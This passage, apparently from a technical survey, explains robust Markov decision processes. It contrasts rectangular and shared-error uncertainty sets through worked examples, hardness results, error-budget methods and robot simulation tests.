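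Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui solved this problem in 2005 for rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the adversary chooses the error for each state and action independently of its other choices. With a norm, the constraint is

‖P(s, a) − P̂(s, a)‖ ≤ β(s, a) for every state s and action a,

where P̂ is the estimated model and β(s, a) a separate radius. In a looser version, the errors are independent across states but may depend on each other across the actions within a state. Either way, the set resembles a peak bound, with states in place of time steps. The adversary can make every estimate as bad as its own limit allows, all at once.

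For these sets, dynamic programming works almost as it does without errors:

v(s) = the maximum over actions of the minimum over permitted P(s, a) of the expected value of r + v(s′).

The adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choices anywhere else, so each minimum is a small separate problem.

Suppose a ship has to get through two narrow passages. The model gives a 0.9 probability of getting through each one, but the true probabilities may be lower by e₁ and e₂.

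| What the designer assumes | Worst errors | Chance of passing both | Chance of passing ten such passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| no errors | 0 and 0 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| each error at most 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| at most one error, of at most 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| e₁² + e₂² ≤ 0.01 | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The separate limits form the smallest rectangular set that contains either of the two sets below them in the table. If one of those two sets describes the errors correctly, a designer who uses separate limits is too pessimistic, and the excess pessimism grows with the number of passages.

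Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue for shared limits by comparing volumes. A ball fills 79 percent of the smallest square around it in two dimensions but only about 0.25 percent of the smallest cube in ten, so nearly all of a large rectangular set lies near corners where many estimates are very wrong together. They consider such combinations very unlikely, which is reasonable if sampling errors are independent. But if the data for all ten passages come from one calm summer, every estimate may be too high, and the corner is then realistic. The outcomes for ten passages, 0.11 and 0.24, also differ much less than the volumes do.

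### What a shared error does to dynamic programming

The ship in the passages example has no choices to make. When an agent does have choices, a shared error can also change the best policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and makes one decision. A single unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects both states. In A, the better action earns 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. In B, the agent can decline to bet and earn nothing, or it can bet, winning 1 with probability p and losing 1 otherwise.

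If each state had its own p, the adversary would set it to 1 in A and to 0 in B. The agent would decline the bet, and its guaranteed average would be 0. With a shared p, the agent can do better by betting half the time in B. Its average is then

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every value of p. A high p hurts the agent in A but helps it in B, so the bet works as insurance.

If the agent is certain to start in B, it should never bet, because p could be 0. The best action in B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in A instead. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the best action in a state from that state's future alone, so it can't produce this policy.

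Shared errors also make learning worthwhile within an episode. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which. After each visit to the good or bad state, it returns to the same choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores history tosses a coin every time and guarantees a return of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only the first time and remembers where its action led guarantees 4.29. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies adversaries of this type, who fix one transition model for the whole run, when the agent maximizes long-run average reward. In the coin example, one wrong guess doesn't affect that average.

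### Computational hardness

For general sets of models, even finding the worst return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless every problem in the class NP has one. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses a road map. A traveller moves between cities and earns 1 on each visit to the home city. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities that follow the roads, as long as the probabilities of leaving each city add up to 1 and so do the probabilities of arriving in each city. The condition on arrivals links the cities' errors. The adversary minimises the return by delaying the traveller's homecoming as long as possible. The longest possible delay is a tour that visits every other city exactly once before coming home, and deciding whether a map has such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*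 (2026) notes that approximating the worst return is also NP-hard.

The same paper describes sets in which every transition probability is a weighted mixture of a few common factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. Dynamic programming still works for these sets, even though an error in one factor affects many states at once.

### "Lightning does not strike twice"

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the number of errors, as in the third row of the passages table. Each state has its own set of possible errors, but at most D errors may occur. D can be small if errors are independent and rare. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 2 percent chance of an error, the paper's formula gives a limit of 6 errors, which holds with at least 95 percent probability. An exact calculation gives a limit of 5.

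The difficulty of finding the best policy depends on when the adversary must choose its errors. If it must choose the faulty states in advance, the problem is NP-hard, even when each state's possible errors lie on a single line segment. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain, or if the adversary decides during the episode and the agent sees each error after it happens. In the second case, dynamic programming works on pairs (s, d), where s is the state and d is the number of errors the adversary has left from its budget D. At each step the adversary either leaves the model alone and keeps d, or changes it and continues with d − 1. Computation grows only linearly with D.

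This is the same device as the remaining budget in an episode attack, but it requires more of the agent, which must recognise an error when it occurs. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot who can see a storm. Grand-Clément considers this requirement a serious limitation, because an agent that sees only the next state can't tell an altered model from bad luck. The same objection applies to k-rectangularity, a generalisation in which the errors so far can leave at most k different sets of possible future errors. A limit of D errors fits this definition with k = D + 1.

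Mannor and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shop that orders stock each day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but occasionally there is a rush of twenty. A policy designed for roughly the expected number of rushes earned almost as much as one that used their true probability. Policies designed for no rushes, or for a rush every day, earned less. The policy for daily rushes corresponds to a rectangular set, so the experiment directly measures the earnings lost by using one. However, the experiment favours limiting the number of rushes, because the simulated rushes were independent from day to day.

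Counting errors gives small and large ones the same weight. Mannor and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which an error of half the permitted size uses half a unit of the budget. This limits the total size of the errors over time, like a bound on an l1 norm, in addition to the limit at each step.

### One norm for all the errors

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues instead use a single norm ball around the whole table of transition probabilities:

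‖P − P̂‖ₚ ≤ β.

With p = 2, the ball sets an energy budget shared by all states and actions. The ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget. The adversary first decides how much error to place at each state and action, then makes the worst use of each share. The worst model puts large errors where the agent goes often and shifts probability in the same direction everywhere, towards states with low expected return.

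This structure leads to a method for evaluating a fixed policy, which uses bisection to estimate how much the adversary can reduce the return. For p = 2, each step requires maximising ‖Ax‖₂ over nonnegative vectors x of length at most β, where A is a matrix computed from the estimated model. Kumar and colleagues approximate this maximum from the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Given equal computing time, the method found models that were much more harmful than those found by random sampling. A standard local optimiser did slightly better than the method on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions.

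They argue that the known hardness proof does not apply to these sets, because it needs many separate linear constraints, which a norm ball with p above 1 lacks. That removes one reason to think the problem is hard, but doesn't show that it is easy. For an arbitrary matrix A, maximising ‖Ax‖₂ over nonnegative vectors is itself NP-hard. An exact and efficient test would have to exploit the special form of A, and the eigenvector method comes without a proof that it finds the maximum. If a test misses the maximum, the method can underestimate the damage and report a return higher than the true worst case.

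### Forces as a substitute for model errors

Designers of robots rarely have a table of transition probabilities, so they often train against forces or false observations and hope that the policy will also tolerate errors in the model. Liang and colleagues tested this by changing the simulated robots' physical parameters after training with GRAD or with one of two versions of RNAC, which trains against uncertain transitions. With stiffer leg joints, the hopper scored 2,692 under GRAD and 2,359 under the better version of RNAC. With a restricted back actuator, HalfCheetah scored 1,369 under GRAD and 1,143 under RNAC, less than a quarter of what either method achieved on the unchanged robot. In these tests, training against perturbations protected against model errors at least as well as training against uncertain transitions did, but neither prepared HalfCheetah for the restricted actuator.
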